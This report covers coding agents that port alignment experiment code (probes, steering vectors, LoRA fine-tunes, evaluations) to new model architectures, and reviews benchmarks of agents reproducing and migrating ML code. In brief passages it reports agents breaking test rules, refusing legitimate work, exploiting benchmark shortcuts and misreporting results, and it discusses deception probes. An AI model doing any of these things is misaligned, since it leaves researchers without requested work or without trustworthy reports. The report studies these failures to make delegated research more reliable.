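# Using coding agents to port alignment experiment code to new model architectures

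## What has to change when an alignment experiment moves to a new model

Alignment researchers study whether AI systems do what their developers intend. Much of their work consists of experiments on language models with downloadable weights. The code for such an experiment reads and changes the numbers inside a model, trains the model further and scores how it behaves. Programmers write this code for one model, so to run the same experiment on a newer one, somebody has to port the code, which means changing it to run correctly on a model it did not originally support.

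Coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, can do this work. They are language models that edit files, run commands and read the results in a loop. How far anyone can trust an agent's port depends on how the two models differ and on whether a mistake stops the program or leaves it running with wrong numbers.

### How a language model turns text into a prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A forward pass is one run of a transformer from input to output. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B is a good first example because its design is plain. Meta's technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), lists the model's dimensions, and a configuration table in *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) gives them in more detail.

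A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with an integer from a vocabulary of 128,256 entries. An embedding table then supplies a vector of 4,096 numbers for every token. That vector is the start of the token's residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each makes two additions to the stream h:

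h ← h + Attention(Norm(h))

h ← h + FeedForward(Norm(h))

Norm rescales the vector to a standard size. Attention moves information between tokens. Each of its 32 heads computes a query for the current token and compares it with the keys of that token and all earlier ones. The head turns these comparisons into weights that sum to one, then uses them to average the tokens' value vectors. The rotary embedding encodes word order by rotating the queries and keys. The 32 query heads share 8 sets of keys and values, four heads to a set, which saves memory and is called grouped-query attention. The feed-forward block processes each token separately. It expands the vector to 14,336 numbers, applies a nonlinear function and shrinks the result back to 4,096.

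After the last layer, the model normalizes the stream once more and multiplies it by an output matrix, which yields one number, called a logit, for each vocabulary entry. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The program then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

### What experiments add to the forward pass

A hook is a function that a researcher attaches to a point in the forward pass to read or replace the values there. An activation cache stores these values, labelled by layer and component. A linear probe is a small classifier that computes a score w·h + b, where h is the residual stream vector and w has one weight for each number in h. After training on labelled examples, it gives high scores to deceptive answers, for example. A steering vector v is a direction the researcher has found that is used to change the model's behaviour. The hook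 replaces h with h + αv, where α sets the strength.

Many experiments also fine-tune the model, and using a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter reduces the computing resources this takes. LoRA keeps a weight matrix W frozen and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. At rank 16, the update to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 131,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix.

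Llama 3.1 8B is a dense model, which means every token passes through the same feed-forward block in each layer. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model has many smaller feed-forward blocks in each layer, called experts, and a router that scores them for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores.

An experiment also depends on software around the model. Chat models take conversations in a fixed format with special marker tokens around each message, and the chat template turns a list of messages into that exact token sequence. Serving engines such as vLLM and SGLang run a model fast for many requests, often with their own rewrite of the model's code. The reference implementation, whose outputs count as correct, is usually the one in Transformers, Hugging Face's model library. The *Transformers documentation* lists "Source of Truth" among the library's core tenets, meaning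 that an implementation must be faithful to the official results.

### The four parts of experiment code

Experiment code falls into four parts, and a new model can break each of them in its own way.

| Part | What the code does | Model changes that break it | A loud error | A silent error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation access | Attaches hooks, fills the activation cache, applies probes and steering vectors | Module names, stream width, number and type of layers, head layout, placement of normalization | A hook path that does not exist | A hook one layer away from the intended one |
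| Fine-tuning | Adds LoRA adapters, computes the loss, saves the result | Names and shapes of weight matrices, experts in place of one feed-forward block, number format of the weights | Adapter targets that match no module | Adapters on only some of the intended matrices |
| Prompt construction | Applies the chat template, finds the token positions to read | Tokenizer, template, special tokens, reasoning mode | A message role that the template rejects | A probe that reads a marker token instead of the answer's last word |
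| Evaluation | Generates answers through a serving engine and scores them | Engine support, parsers for reasoning and tool calls, stop tokens, default sampling settings | An engine version that cannot load the model | A score computed on cut-off or missing text |

Much of the work on activation access is handling differences in names. The *HuggingFace Model Analysis Guide* for TransformerLens, an interpretability library, explains to contributors how to write an architecture adapter, the code that maps one model family's module names and tensor shapes onto the library's common names. For instance, the attention block's output matrix may be called `o_proj`, `out_proj`, `dense` or `c_proj`, depending on the family. The guide ends with a decision tree of five questions about the type of normalization, the position embedding, whether queries, keys and values share one matrix, whether the feed-forward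 block has a gate, and whether there are fewer key-value heads than query heads. These questions cover the Llama line well, but they leave out whether every layer has attention, which is the most important question for some recent models.

### Loud and silent errors

A loud error stops the program or prints a warning, so it wastes time but does little other harm. *Legacy model contribution*, Hugging Face's guide to adding models to Transformers, tells contributors to expect wrong shapes and names when they convert a model's weights. It recommends writing assertions to catch the wrong shapes and printing the weights' names to compare them.

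The same guide describes several silent errors, which let the code run but return plausible, wrong numbers. A missing residual connection, a position embedding that lacks the original's offset, or dropout (random zeroing of values, meant only for training) left on will each make the output differ from the original model's without raising an exception. Weight initialization can cause a worse error. Transformers runs its initialization routine after loading the checkpoint, so if a contributor's routine sets values in place instead of through the library's helper functions, it overwrites the loaded weights with random values. Transformers now has an automatic rule against this for its own models, but the rule doesn't cover custom model classes outside the library, so an experiment that uses one needs its own check.

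Hooks can also fail silently. Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5 Moe* documentation warns that calling a module's `forward` method directly "silently ignores" the pre- and post-processing steps that a normal call would run. In PyTorch, those steps include any hooks on that module. A steering experiment that calls `forward` directly on the hooked module therefore runs the model unsteered, which makes it look as though steering has no effect.

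Silent errors are worse when the result is a safety claim, because many such claims rest on not finding something, such as signs of deception in a probe's output or misbehavior in a fine-tuned model. A broken probe or a failed fine-tuning run can produce the same result, and some real findings look like this too. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to tell deceptive from honest arguments by Llama and Qwen models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The probes did no better than chance on the 1.5B models, reached 70–80% on models above 7B, and exceeded 90% on the reasoning versions. A researcher who ports a probe, reads the wrong token position and gets 50% could therefore cite the 1.5B result as a reason to believe the number.

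A truth probe can score far below chance because of its training data or a labelling error, even when the model still represents the truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines truth probes whose AUROC falls far below 0.5. (AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) Probes fitted only on compliant contexts scored near zero at the final layer, while probes fitted on a mix of compliant and deceptive contexts reached 1.000 there. In compliant contexts the model gives the true answer, so a probe fitted only on them cannot separate the truth from what the model says. The choice of training data caused the low scores, and there was no coding error. But a port that swaps the two labels would also push a good probe's score towards zero. Either problem could be mistaken for evidence that the model has learned to hide what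 it knows or has stopped representing it.

Coding agents, or at least the loop they work in, are better suited to fixing errors that stop a script than to finding silent ones, which matter more here. An agent that runs a script, reads the error message and edits the code until the message goes away has no signal for an error that produces no message. Some repairs even turn a visible error into a silent one. For example, if a hook fails on layers that lack an attention block, skipping those layers lets the script finish, but the resulting average covers fewer layers than its label indicates.

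### An illustration: from Llama 3.1 8B to Qwen3.5-35B-A3B

Suppose a researcher has an experiment on Llama 3.1 8B with four parts: a linear probe for deceptive answers, a steering vector meant to make the model more honest, a LoRA fine-tune that trains it to deceive, and a behavioural evaluation that counts the model's lies. She asks a coding agent to port all four to Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The two models differ in almost every number the code might depend on.

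Llama's release date comes from Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* model card, and the other Llama details come from the report and configuration table already mentioned. The newer model's sizes come from Qwen's card for the base version and match the defaults in Hugging Face's configuration class. Its release date comes from the news list in Qwen (2026).

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 23 July 2024 | 24 February 2026 |
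| Parameters | 8 billion, all active | 35 billion, 3 billion active per token |
| Layers | 32 | 40 |
| Width of the residual stream | 4,096 | 2,048 |
| Block that mixes tokens | Attention in every layer | Gated DeltaNet in 30 layers, gated attention in 10 |
| Attention heads (query / key-value) | 32 / 8 | 16 / 2 |
| Size of an attention head | 128 | 256 |
| Feed-forward part of a layer | One block, width 14,336 | 256 experts of width 512; each token uses 8, plus 1 shared expert |
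| Vocabulary | 128,256 | 248,320 (padded) |
| Beginning-of-text token | ID 128000 | None in the class defaults |
| Context length in tokens | 131,072 | 262,144 |
| Input | Text | Text, images, video |

The largest change is in token mixing. In each group of four Qwen layers, the first three use Gated DeltaNet and the fourth uses attention. Keras' *Qwen3_5Backbone model* describes the Gated DeltaNet layers as recurrent linear attention, which carries a running summary from token to token instead of comparing each token with all earlier ones. Code that plots which tokens a head attends to therefore has no attention weights to plot in 30 of the 40 layers.

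The old probe raises an error on the new model because its 4,096 weights do not fit a residual stream of 2,048 numbers. The researcher has to fit a new probe and find a new steering vector, and she has no reason to expect the old strength α to suit it. Reusing the old layer number raises no error. If the original code read layer 16, halfway up Llama, the same number is valid in Qwen but falls at 40% of the depth. Layers are also counted in different ways. The list of hidden states that Transformers returns starts with the output of the embedding table, so it has 33 entries for a model with 32 layers, and *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) accordingly lists Llama 3.1 8B with "33 layers". Entry 16 of that list is the output of the sixteenth layer, but a hook on the module with index 16 reads the seventeenth. A probe trained on one and applied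 at the other would probably still work, but less well, so the mistake is hard to notice.

Head-level code has a similar weakness because it often computes head size as the stream width divided by the number of heads. This gives the correct size for Llama (4,096 / 32 = 128), but for Qwen it gives 2,048 / 16 = 128 when the true size is 256. Depending on how the code reshapes the tensor, it then either crashes or splits every head in two and reports results for 32 half-heads. Smaller differences have also required code changes. *Weight Patching* (2026), which intervenes on the weights of single heads, had to slice Llama-3.1-8B differently from Llama-2-13B because only the newer model shares key-value heads.

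The LoRA fine-tune has to account for where the new model's weights are. Based on the table, the feed-forward blocks hold about 5.6 of Llama's 8 billion parameters, and the routed experts hold about 32 of Qwen's 35 billion. An adapter configuration that covers the attention matrices but misses the experts will train without error and leave over nine tenths of the model unchanged. That may be a sensible choice, but the researcher should be the one to make it. Prompt construction is somewhat easier with Qwen because the chat template's marker tokens are already trained, even in the base model. A LoRA fine-tune that uses the official template can therefore leave the embeddings frozen.

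The command that launches the model server for evaluation has to change. vLLM's *Qwen3.5 35B A3B* recipe starts the server with a parser that separates the model's reasoning from its answer, and the recipe's tool-use settings add another parser for tool calls. Without the reasoning parser, a script that counts lies may score the model's reasoning as part of its answer.

For these details, the configuration file that comes with the weights is a safer source for an agent than the documentation, which doesn't cover all of them. Hugging Face's page for the model class has "TODO" in place of the description and usage example, and it gives the model's release date as 1 January 2026, almost eight weeks before the date in Qwen's own list. The class also defaults to a maximum of 32,768 positions, an eighth of the context length on the model card.

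### How often new architectures appear

The Transformers library supported 40 architectures when version 4 came out in late 2020 and over 400 in December 2025, having added one to three new models a week for five years, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers v5* (2025). With version 5, the library moved from a release every five weeks to one every week so that users get new models sooner, according to the release notes reproduced in *pypi transformers 5.0.0*.

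The autumn of 2026 gives a feel for what these releases contain. Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026) has version 5.21.0 on 26 October, with support for Flint, a mixture-of-experts model from the company Recursive. Most of Flint's layers attend only to the current token and the previous 512, the remaining layers use full attention without any position encoding, and the first two layers have no experts. Version 5.22.0 followed three days later with Mistral Large 4, which has 128 routed experts and uses 4 per token. On the same day Hugging Face had to patch 5.21, because a change to the library had broken the way vLLM loads some models' code, so a port can stop working when no new model is involved. Raschka (2026), in *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog*, added seven architectures to his collection of diagrams on 2 November alone, and two days later Kimi K3.1 Pro, which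 combines two further attention variants. (His dates are those of the diagrams, and some of the models are older.)

Models with different names can share an architecture. In *Architectural Comparison*, a post on the Hugging Face page of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a user noticed that the model's published layout was identical to that of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, including the layer pattern. Hooks and adapters may need little more than a changed model name to move between the two, but the chat template and evaluation settings would still need checking.

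## How well agents reproduce published machine learning experiments

Much of the evidence on whether agents can handle experiment code comes from benchmarks in which an agent gets a published paper's code, text or both and has to obtain the paper's results. *From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reproduction, which is running the existing code, from replication, which is rewriting the code from the paper's description. Porting lies between the two because most of the old code stays and some of it has to be rewritten.

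Several of the scores below come from 2024 and 2025 models. Current agents would probably score higher, but these scores still help show which kinds of task are harder.

### Running a paper's own code

CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce published results. At its hardest level, the agent receives a paper's code, data and README file, and has to install the software, run the code and answer questions about the output. The original test has 45 such tasks from computer science, medicine and the social sciences. The best agent scored around 20% when the benchmark was new.

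Sayash Kapoor, one of the benchmark's creators, declared it solved in a post titled *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, which the project's news page, *Insights*, dates to 3 December 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 42% with the creators' own scaffold (the program that gives a model its tools and runs its loop). It scored 78% when Nicholas Carlini ran it in Claude Code, and 95% after the team corrected grading errors he had reported. The percentages on the official leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, work out to 19 of 45 tasks, then 35 of 45, then 42 of 44, so the new scaffold added 16 tasks and the regrading added 7.

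Some grading errors came from how the creators set the range of acceptable answers. They had run each paper's code three times and used the spread of the results. Where all three runs gave exactly the same number, the range had no width, so a tiny floating-point difference counted as a failure. A parity test for a port can have the same problem if its tolerance comes from repeated runs of one implementation on one machine. Some other questions had more than one valid reading, and the team removed one task because its dataset was no longer online.

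Some of the benchmark's errors had made agents look better than they were. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read agents' logs and found errors in 15 tasks and possible shortcuts in 20, such as an answer that an agent could sometimes read from an output file already in the repository. Agents can still score near the ceiling on the corrected version, which has 39 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved all of them in the creators' scaffold, and several agents running in Codex solved 38. Scores still depend heavily on the scaffold. At the same reasoning setting, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 95% of the tasks in Codex and 51% in the creators' scaffold, so a score for the model alone is a weak predictor of how a particular agent will do.

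In the logs, agents succeeded in 95.2% of the 269 cases where they found the cause of a failure and made a targeted fix, but in 67.8% of the 59 cases where they abandoned the original implementation and rewrote it. The gap was about the same (96% against 68%) on the 26 tasks where both strategies occurred, which suggests that it doesn't arise merely because agents rewrite code on harder tasks. A researcher who delegates a port therefore has some reason to ask for small edits to the existing code, and to check more carefully any code that the agent has replaced.

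Nadgir and colleagues also sorted 56 failures by cause. The largest group, with 18 cases, was wrong metrics or computations, which are silent errors. In one case, Opus 4.5 could not load a Java package, so it switched to a simplified computation that left out the paper's preprocessing, and it reported the wrong value. Agents did much better with an error that was obvious but had an obscure cause. One paper's PyTorch code crashed because the working directory's path was too long for a 108-byte limit on socket names. Agents in several scaffolds found the cause and turned off the parallel data loading that needed the sockets.

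In repeated runs with five OpenAI models, the agents' confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than guessing would. The agents passed 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32.1%. Their confidence fell as the number of failed shell commands rose, but that number was unrelated to success.

Nadgir and colleagues ran a small randomized study in which five of them reproduced results from 20 papers. Each person worked on some papers alone and on others with GPT-5.4 in Codex. Sessions without the agent took 2.11 times as long. Five of the 25 solo sessions reached the three-hour limit, while none of the 25 sessions with the agent did. In 19 of the sessions with the agent, it needed no help after a person had started it. The study had no verified answers to check the results against, so it is evidence about speed but not correctness.

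CORE-Bench's papers are also easier than average. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) points out that they come from CodeOcean, a site for runnable research code, which favours projects that already reproduce. According to Kapoor's post, the team also kept only repositories that run in under 45 minutes and asked for only some of each paper's results. Current agents, then, do well at getting an experiment of this size to run with the original model. This is a good first step in a port because it gives the researcher a working baseline before anything changes.

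### Writing code that is missing

The tasks in AutoExperiment, a benchmark by Kim and colleagues, are closer to the editing that a port requires. They took the code of four machine learning papers and chose 85 functions that the experiments depend on. In each task, they replaced the body of one or more functions with a line that raises an error. The agent gets the modified code, the command that runs the experiment and the paper's text without its numerical results. It has to write the missing function bodies, run the experiment and report the numbers. It passes if every number is within 5% of what the original code produces.

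The best agent, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed 36.5% of the tasks when one function was missing and 9.6% when two were missing. With five missing, most models passed close to none. Compounding errors would explain much of this drop. An agent with an independent 36.5% chance of getting each function right would get two right about 13% of the time. Newer agents would start from a higher success rate, but their errors would compound in the same way. An agent that makes each edit correctly 95% of the time would complete a port with ten independent edits without a mistake about 60% of the time.

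Running an agent several times helps if someone can tell which attempt is right. An agent using OpenAI's GPT-4o passed 35.3% of the one-function tasks on a single attempt, and at least one of five attempts succeeded on 48.2%. The figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet were 31.8% and 42.2%. The five-attempt figures assume that a correct attempt is always identified, which is possible in the benchmark because the original results are known. When Kim and colleagues had the model choose among its own attempts, the pass rate still improved, but by less. A port has no published results for the new model, so running an agent five times helps much less unless the researcher has good tests.

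The benchmark also gives a rough measure of how often agents fix a crash but leave code that gives wrong results, which is the error that matters most in a port. The agents' first attempt crashed 69.4% of the time. In 29.1% of runs the agent recovered and got the code to run, but in only 18.6% did it end up with correct working code. If the second group is part of the first, as the wording suggests, then over a third of the repaired programs ran but gave wrong results. The agents used older models, so the share may well be lower now.

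When one function was missing, taking away the paper hardly mattered, with GPT-4o's pass rate falling from 35.3% to 34.1%. Agents could often infer the missing function from the code around it, and they tended to imitate that code more than they followed the paper. That is reasonable when the code is correct, but in a port it contains the old model's assumptions. An agent that writes a new hook in the style of the old ones could, for example, copy the head-size calculation that fails on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

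PaperBench tests full replication. The agent gets a paper and has to write the whole codebase from scratch, and a grader scores the result against a rubric. A port rarely needs this much new code. The closest equivalent is rebuilding a component instead of adapting it, and extra care seems useful there, based on the CORE-Bench logs.

*EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) requires the agent to plan each experiment as well as code it. Its 461 tasks come from 51 papers at two leading machine learning conferences. The agent receives a research question, a general description of the method and the paper's repository with the relevant scripts removed. A language model grades the design, implementation and conclusion, and a separate program checks whether the code runs in a clean environment.

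The agents failed at every stage. Kon and colleagues report these rates for the main problems:

| Stage | Problem | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Design variables misclassified | 16.1% |
| Implementation | Essential components missing | 39.7% |
| Execution | Environment or dependencies misconfigured | 29.4% |
| Execution | Errors in the script itself | 23.8% |

Only 0.5% of the best agent's experiments ran and were correct in every respect. That agent used OpenAI's o3-mini, and the others used models of a similar age, so 0.5% is not a reliable estimate of the current success rate. The gap between how often code runs and how often it is also right is more informative. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 33.2% of the implementations that Kon and colleagues executed ran successfully, but only 14.9% ran and were also appropriate for the experiment. More than half of the implementations that ran were therefore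 wrong for the experiment. Missing components are the most common problem in the table, and they could easily go unnoticed in a port.

### Research engineering against the clock

RE-Bench compares agents with human experts on seven research-engineering problems, under the same time limits of up to eight hours. An automatic verifier scores the results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) places RE-Bench among the many tests in which an agent improves a fixed metric. The paper cites newer work of this kind in which agents beat human experts, for instance at optimizing the training of GPT-2-level models.

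*1GC-7RC* (Kampa, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent test with the same general design. Seven agents from April 2026 each had to improve training scripts for seven tasks on a single graphics card, with 40 to 120 minutes per task. Over 245 runs, performance and reliability varied widely between model families. Some agents broke the rules of the test, and some refused to do legitimate work.

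Success on these tasks shows that agents can write training code, use the hardware and improve a score. These skills carry over to the parts of a port limited by speed or memory, such as fitting a larger model onto the available GPUs. They carry over less well to making the port correct, because a port has no score to maximize. If a ported fine-tuning script has a lower loss than expected, it might be better, or it might be computing the loss on the wrong tokens. In the second case, an agent that treats the lower loss as progress would keep the bug.

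### Interpretability work by agents

Two recent papers test agents on research that reads and changes a model's activations. Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, look at work with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that approximates a residual stream vector h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + Σ z_f d_f

Here b is a constant vector, d_f is the direction for feature f, and z_f is the feature's activation, which is zero for most features on any given token. Many features correspond to a recognizable concept. For such a feature, adding αd_f to h steers the model towards its concept, as with any other steering vector.

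Each of the benchmark's 20 tasks specifies a concept, such as text in Portuguese, and a layer of Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT. The agent must find the feature that best represents the concept among 131,072 candidates. It writes test sentences, sends them to a ready-made interface and receives the features' activations. After the agent submits one feature, the evaluator measures three things: how strongly the feature activates compared with the rest of the dictionary, how well it separates texts with the concept from similar texts without it, and how well it steers the model's output towards the concept. For steering, a language model rates how much the output expresses the concept, from 0 to 4. The steering score is the increase over the better of two controls, the unsteered model and a random direction of the same size, as a percentage of the scale's maximum.

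Ten agents took part, with three runs each. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had the best overall score at 65.8, just ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 65.4. A set of reference features selected by experts scored 85.6. This is a demanding standard but not a usual human baseline, because the experts weren't asked to do the same search with the same tools. The best agent nearly matched the reference on separating texts, scoring 92.9 against 98.9. On steering, Grok 4.6 was the best agent but scored only 31.5, against 57.8 for the reference.

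Moving a steering experiment to a new model requires finding a new direction. An agent may well find one that separates honest from dishonest answers almost perfectly but has little effect when the hook adds it to the residual stream. Good separation is therefore weak evidence that the steering part of the port works.

Tan and colleagues also found that agents misread their own measurements. In the Portuguese task, Opus 5 wrote sensible matched sentences in three languages, then chose a feature that responded more strongly to the English sentence (4.50) than to the Portuguese one (3.81). In its search for a cat feature, the same model found one that responded to sentences about cats, tested it on "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter", and rejected it because it was only detecting the letters. The agent could design a control but did not always act on the result. Reviewers of an agent's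 port should check the control measurements as well as the agent's description of them.

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, question whether matching a published result is a good test. They studied circuits, the sets of attention heads and feed-forward blocks that together perform a particular task in a model. Their agent, which used Claude Opus 4.1, received the circuits from six published analyses and had to explain what each component does. It had TransformerLens tools for viewing attention patterns, projecting hidden states onto the vocabulary and swapping activations between two prompts. GPT-5 then judged whether the agent's explanations matched those in the papers.

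The agent looked competitive with the human experts, but a simpler system that saw a fixed set of results and ran no experiments of its own did about as well. This led Haklay and colleagues to look more closely, and they found evidence that Opus 4.1 had memorized at least one of the published findings and could guess others from superficial cues. The published explanations were not always reliable either. An earlier paper had described one attention head in the small model Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but when Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them.

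These problems affect the common practice of checking a port by reproducing a famous result on the new code. If the agent knows what the answer should be, it can stop debugging as soon as the output looks right, or interpret ambiguous output in favour of the known answer. And if the published result is partly wrong, a correct port will appear to fail. An unpublished result that the researcher obtained herself on the old model is a better target, because the agent can't recall it and she can rerun the old code if the new result differs.

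### Good engineering and rejected papers

The study by Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the most freedom of any covered here. They took the research questions from two unpublished conference submissions and let an agent work on each for six days, with $3,000 of credit for model use and additional credit for GPUs. One question was whether developers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing its weights. The other was how to detect that a model for tabular data has become less accurate on new data. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8 in an open scaffold called OpenClaw. The submissions' authors then reviewed the agents' papers.

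They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did better at the engineering. They debugged GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and overcame every technical obstacle except a bug in the scaffold, which the researchers patched. Apart from that patch, people stepped in only to extend the deadline and to ask for a more readable text. Nine of the 11 colleagues who made a prediction about this beforehand wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they could not resolve.

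The reviewers criticised poor judgement. In the tabular project, the agent tried a few of the model's internal signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no internal signal could work. One reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy. If a broken probe failed to detect deception, an agent that reasons this way could mistake the failure for a finding about the model.

The agents also lost track of instructions over several days. Both papers exceeded the page limit, and only one of the two agents used the paid review the researchers had told them to get. A port would usually take much less time, but an agent could still lose track of a long list of requirements given at the start of a session. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had faked or hidden results. Subordinate agents misreported results five times, and the main agent, which had instructions to double-check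 their work, caught all five.

In one case, an agent found a silent error by itself. After getting a negative result, it repeated the experiment on a second tabular model, and the new numbers seemed to reverse the finding. It checked the statistics and discovered a mistake. The surprise may have prompted the check, and an error that agreed with the earlier finding might have gone unnoticed.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The authors also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement will happen soon. The positive finding about engineering is harder to attribute to those views, since it went against what most of the authors' colleagues expected. A repeat of the tabular project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex had many of the same failings, so the scaffold probably isn't their main cause.

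### How close these tests come to a port

Each test covers some of the work in a port and leaves out another part.

| Test | What it resembles in a port | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench | Getting the old experiment to run before changing it | Any change to the experiment |
| AutoExperiment | Rewriting individual functions in working code | Finding the functions that need a change, since the missing ones raise errors |
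| PaperBench | Rebuilding a component from its description | Old code whose behaviour has to be preserved |
| EXP-Bench | Adapting a repository to a described experiment | Models that the repository cannot already run |
| RE-Bench | Making training code work within a time limit | Faithfulness to an earlier experiment |
| SAEScientist-Bench | Finding a new steering direction | Writing the code that reads the activations |
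| Circuit analyses by Haklay and colleagues | Interpreting heads and feed-forward blocks | Making the interpretability library support the model |
| Research projects in Kirgis and colleagues | Running many experiments over several days | A separate check of whether the code is correct |

None of the scores in this section measures how well an agent ports code to a new architecture. CORE-Bench and AutoExperiment compare an agent's numbers with those from the paper's own code. In EXP-Bench, the reference solution always consists of scripts that were already in the repository, so a correct answer never requires adding support for a new kind of model. SAEScientist-Bench uses one model throughout, and Haklay and colleagues kept the models from the original circuit analyses. PaperBench gives the agent no code to port, and RE-Bench rewards improvement on a metric. Benchmarks for migrating existing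 software are closer to this task, although most of that software does not involve a model's activations.

The closest case comes from Kirgis and colleagues' personality project. The agent repeated a negative finding on Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and on a Llama 3 model, so it moved an experiment from one model family to another without human help. But the reviewers graded the paper as a whole, and nobody tested separately whether the code measured the same thing on both families.

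## How well agents migrate code and modify inference software

Four benchmarks from 2026 cover engineering work that is closer to porting, because the agent has to preserve existing behaviour while the code around it changes. In one, agents rewrite model code for a different library, and in the other three they change the software that trains and runs models.

### Rewriting a model for another library

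In *T2J-BENCH*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked agents to convert 63 PyTorch codebases into equivalent versions in JAX, Google's library for numerical computing. A PyTorch model is an object that stores its own weights, but JAX compiles functions that store nothing, so the program has to pass the weights in as an argument. This means an agent can't translate the code line by line.

These tasks keep the model and change the library, while an alignment port usually keeps the library and changes the model. In both cases the agent has trusted code to compare with. In T2J-Bench this is the original PyTorch version, and in a port it is the new model's reference implementation, which doesn't cover the experiment's hooks or probes.

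In 45 of the tasks, the code fine-tunes a model with LoRA adapters. These tasks combine 15 model families with three training methods: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning with PPO. In the other 18, the code is a small serving engine. The agent gets the source code and the published weights, and must also write the code that converts the weights. It has three hours on a machine with one H100 GPU.

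The grader runs the result on a machine with no network connection and no PyTorch. Otherwise an agent could import the original library and pass off its outputs as those of the new code. The grader then compares the new code's outputs with ones that Feng and colleagues recorded from the original, and computes a reward between 0 and 1:

R = s_spec × (0.5 s_num + 0.5 s_beh)

Here s_spec is the share of checks passed on structure, interface and independence from PyTorch. The numeric score s_num measures how closely single steps match, such as a forward pass or a gradient. The behaviour score s_beh measures how closely whole training runs and text generation match. A migration that passes every s_spec check and scores 0.6 on s_num and 0.8 on s_beh gets a reward of 0.7. A migration that depends on PyTorch gets a reward of zero. If the code crashes during a check, that check scores zero. JAX versions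 written by the benchmark's creators scored 0.980, so the tasks are solvable.

The best existing agent, Claude Opus 5 in the open-source scaffold OpenCode, reached 0.676. It scored 0.927 on structure, 0.741 on behaviour and 0.670 on numbers, so its code usually had the right form but often failed to reproduce the original's results.

When Claude Code attempted the 63 tasks, the forward pass gave different outputs in 2.7 of them on average over three runs. Quantities specific to the training method differed in 17.0, and generated text or the stored keys and values differed in 29.7. These counts may be too low because they exclude checks that never ran after an earlier crash. The model itself seems easier to get right than the code that trains it or generates text with it, so that code needs closer checking. With Opus 5, Claude Code's reward was 0.854 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.538 for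 PPO.

Giving agents more time did not reliably improve their migrations. When Feng and colleagues told the OpenCode agent to continue working on its finished migration, the reward fell from 0.676 to 0.628, and then to about 0.60 after another continuation. Their own scaffold, TwinHarness, worked better. It makes the agent run the old and new code on the same inputs, list the differences, fix them and repeat the comparison. After two rounds with Opus 5 in Claude Code, TwinHarness reached 0.723, compared with 0.658 for two ordinary rounds. In OpenCode, the second round made 22 of the 63 migrations worse under ordinary continuation but only 2 under TwinHarness. A researcher can copy this method by giving the agent a script that compares its port with the reference implementation, and by saving each version that passes.

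### Adding a new model to a serving engine

*SWE-Serve* (Williams, Farris and colleagues, 2026) contains 53 tasks built from changes merged into SGLang since December 2025. The agent gets the code from before the change and a description of the behaviour it should add. The developers' own solutions change a median of 553 lines in seven files. An attempt ends after 210 minutes or 350 steps. Hidden tests then check both the new and the existing behaviour, and the attempt succeeds only if every test passes.

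Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did best, each solving 75% of the tasks per attempt. The median of the 11 models was 64%. The models averaged only 42.9% on the 12 tasks about supporting models and backends, the lowest of the benchmark's six task groups. Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 did best on these tasks, at 72%.

Judging by their titles, three tasks are about serving a new model family, and one of these families is Qwen3.5, which includes the model in the earlier porting illustration. Each task had 33 attempts, three from each model:

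| Task | Passed every test | Failed only the live-server tests | Failed other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDAR, dense and MoE | 10 | 17 | 6 |
| Qwen3.5, dense and MoE | 9 | 16 | 8 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| Total | 35 | 49 | 15 |

Only 35% of the attempts succeeded, but 85% would have succeeded without the live-server tests. Those tests start a server with the published weights and send it requests through its public interface. For Gemma 4, they check, among other things, that the server routes each token to the top 8 of the model's 128 experts, answers requests with text and images, and returns the log probabilities of a batch in the right order. About half of the Gemma 4 patches passed every other test but failed at least one live-server test.

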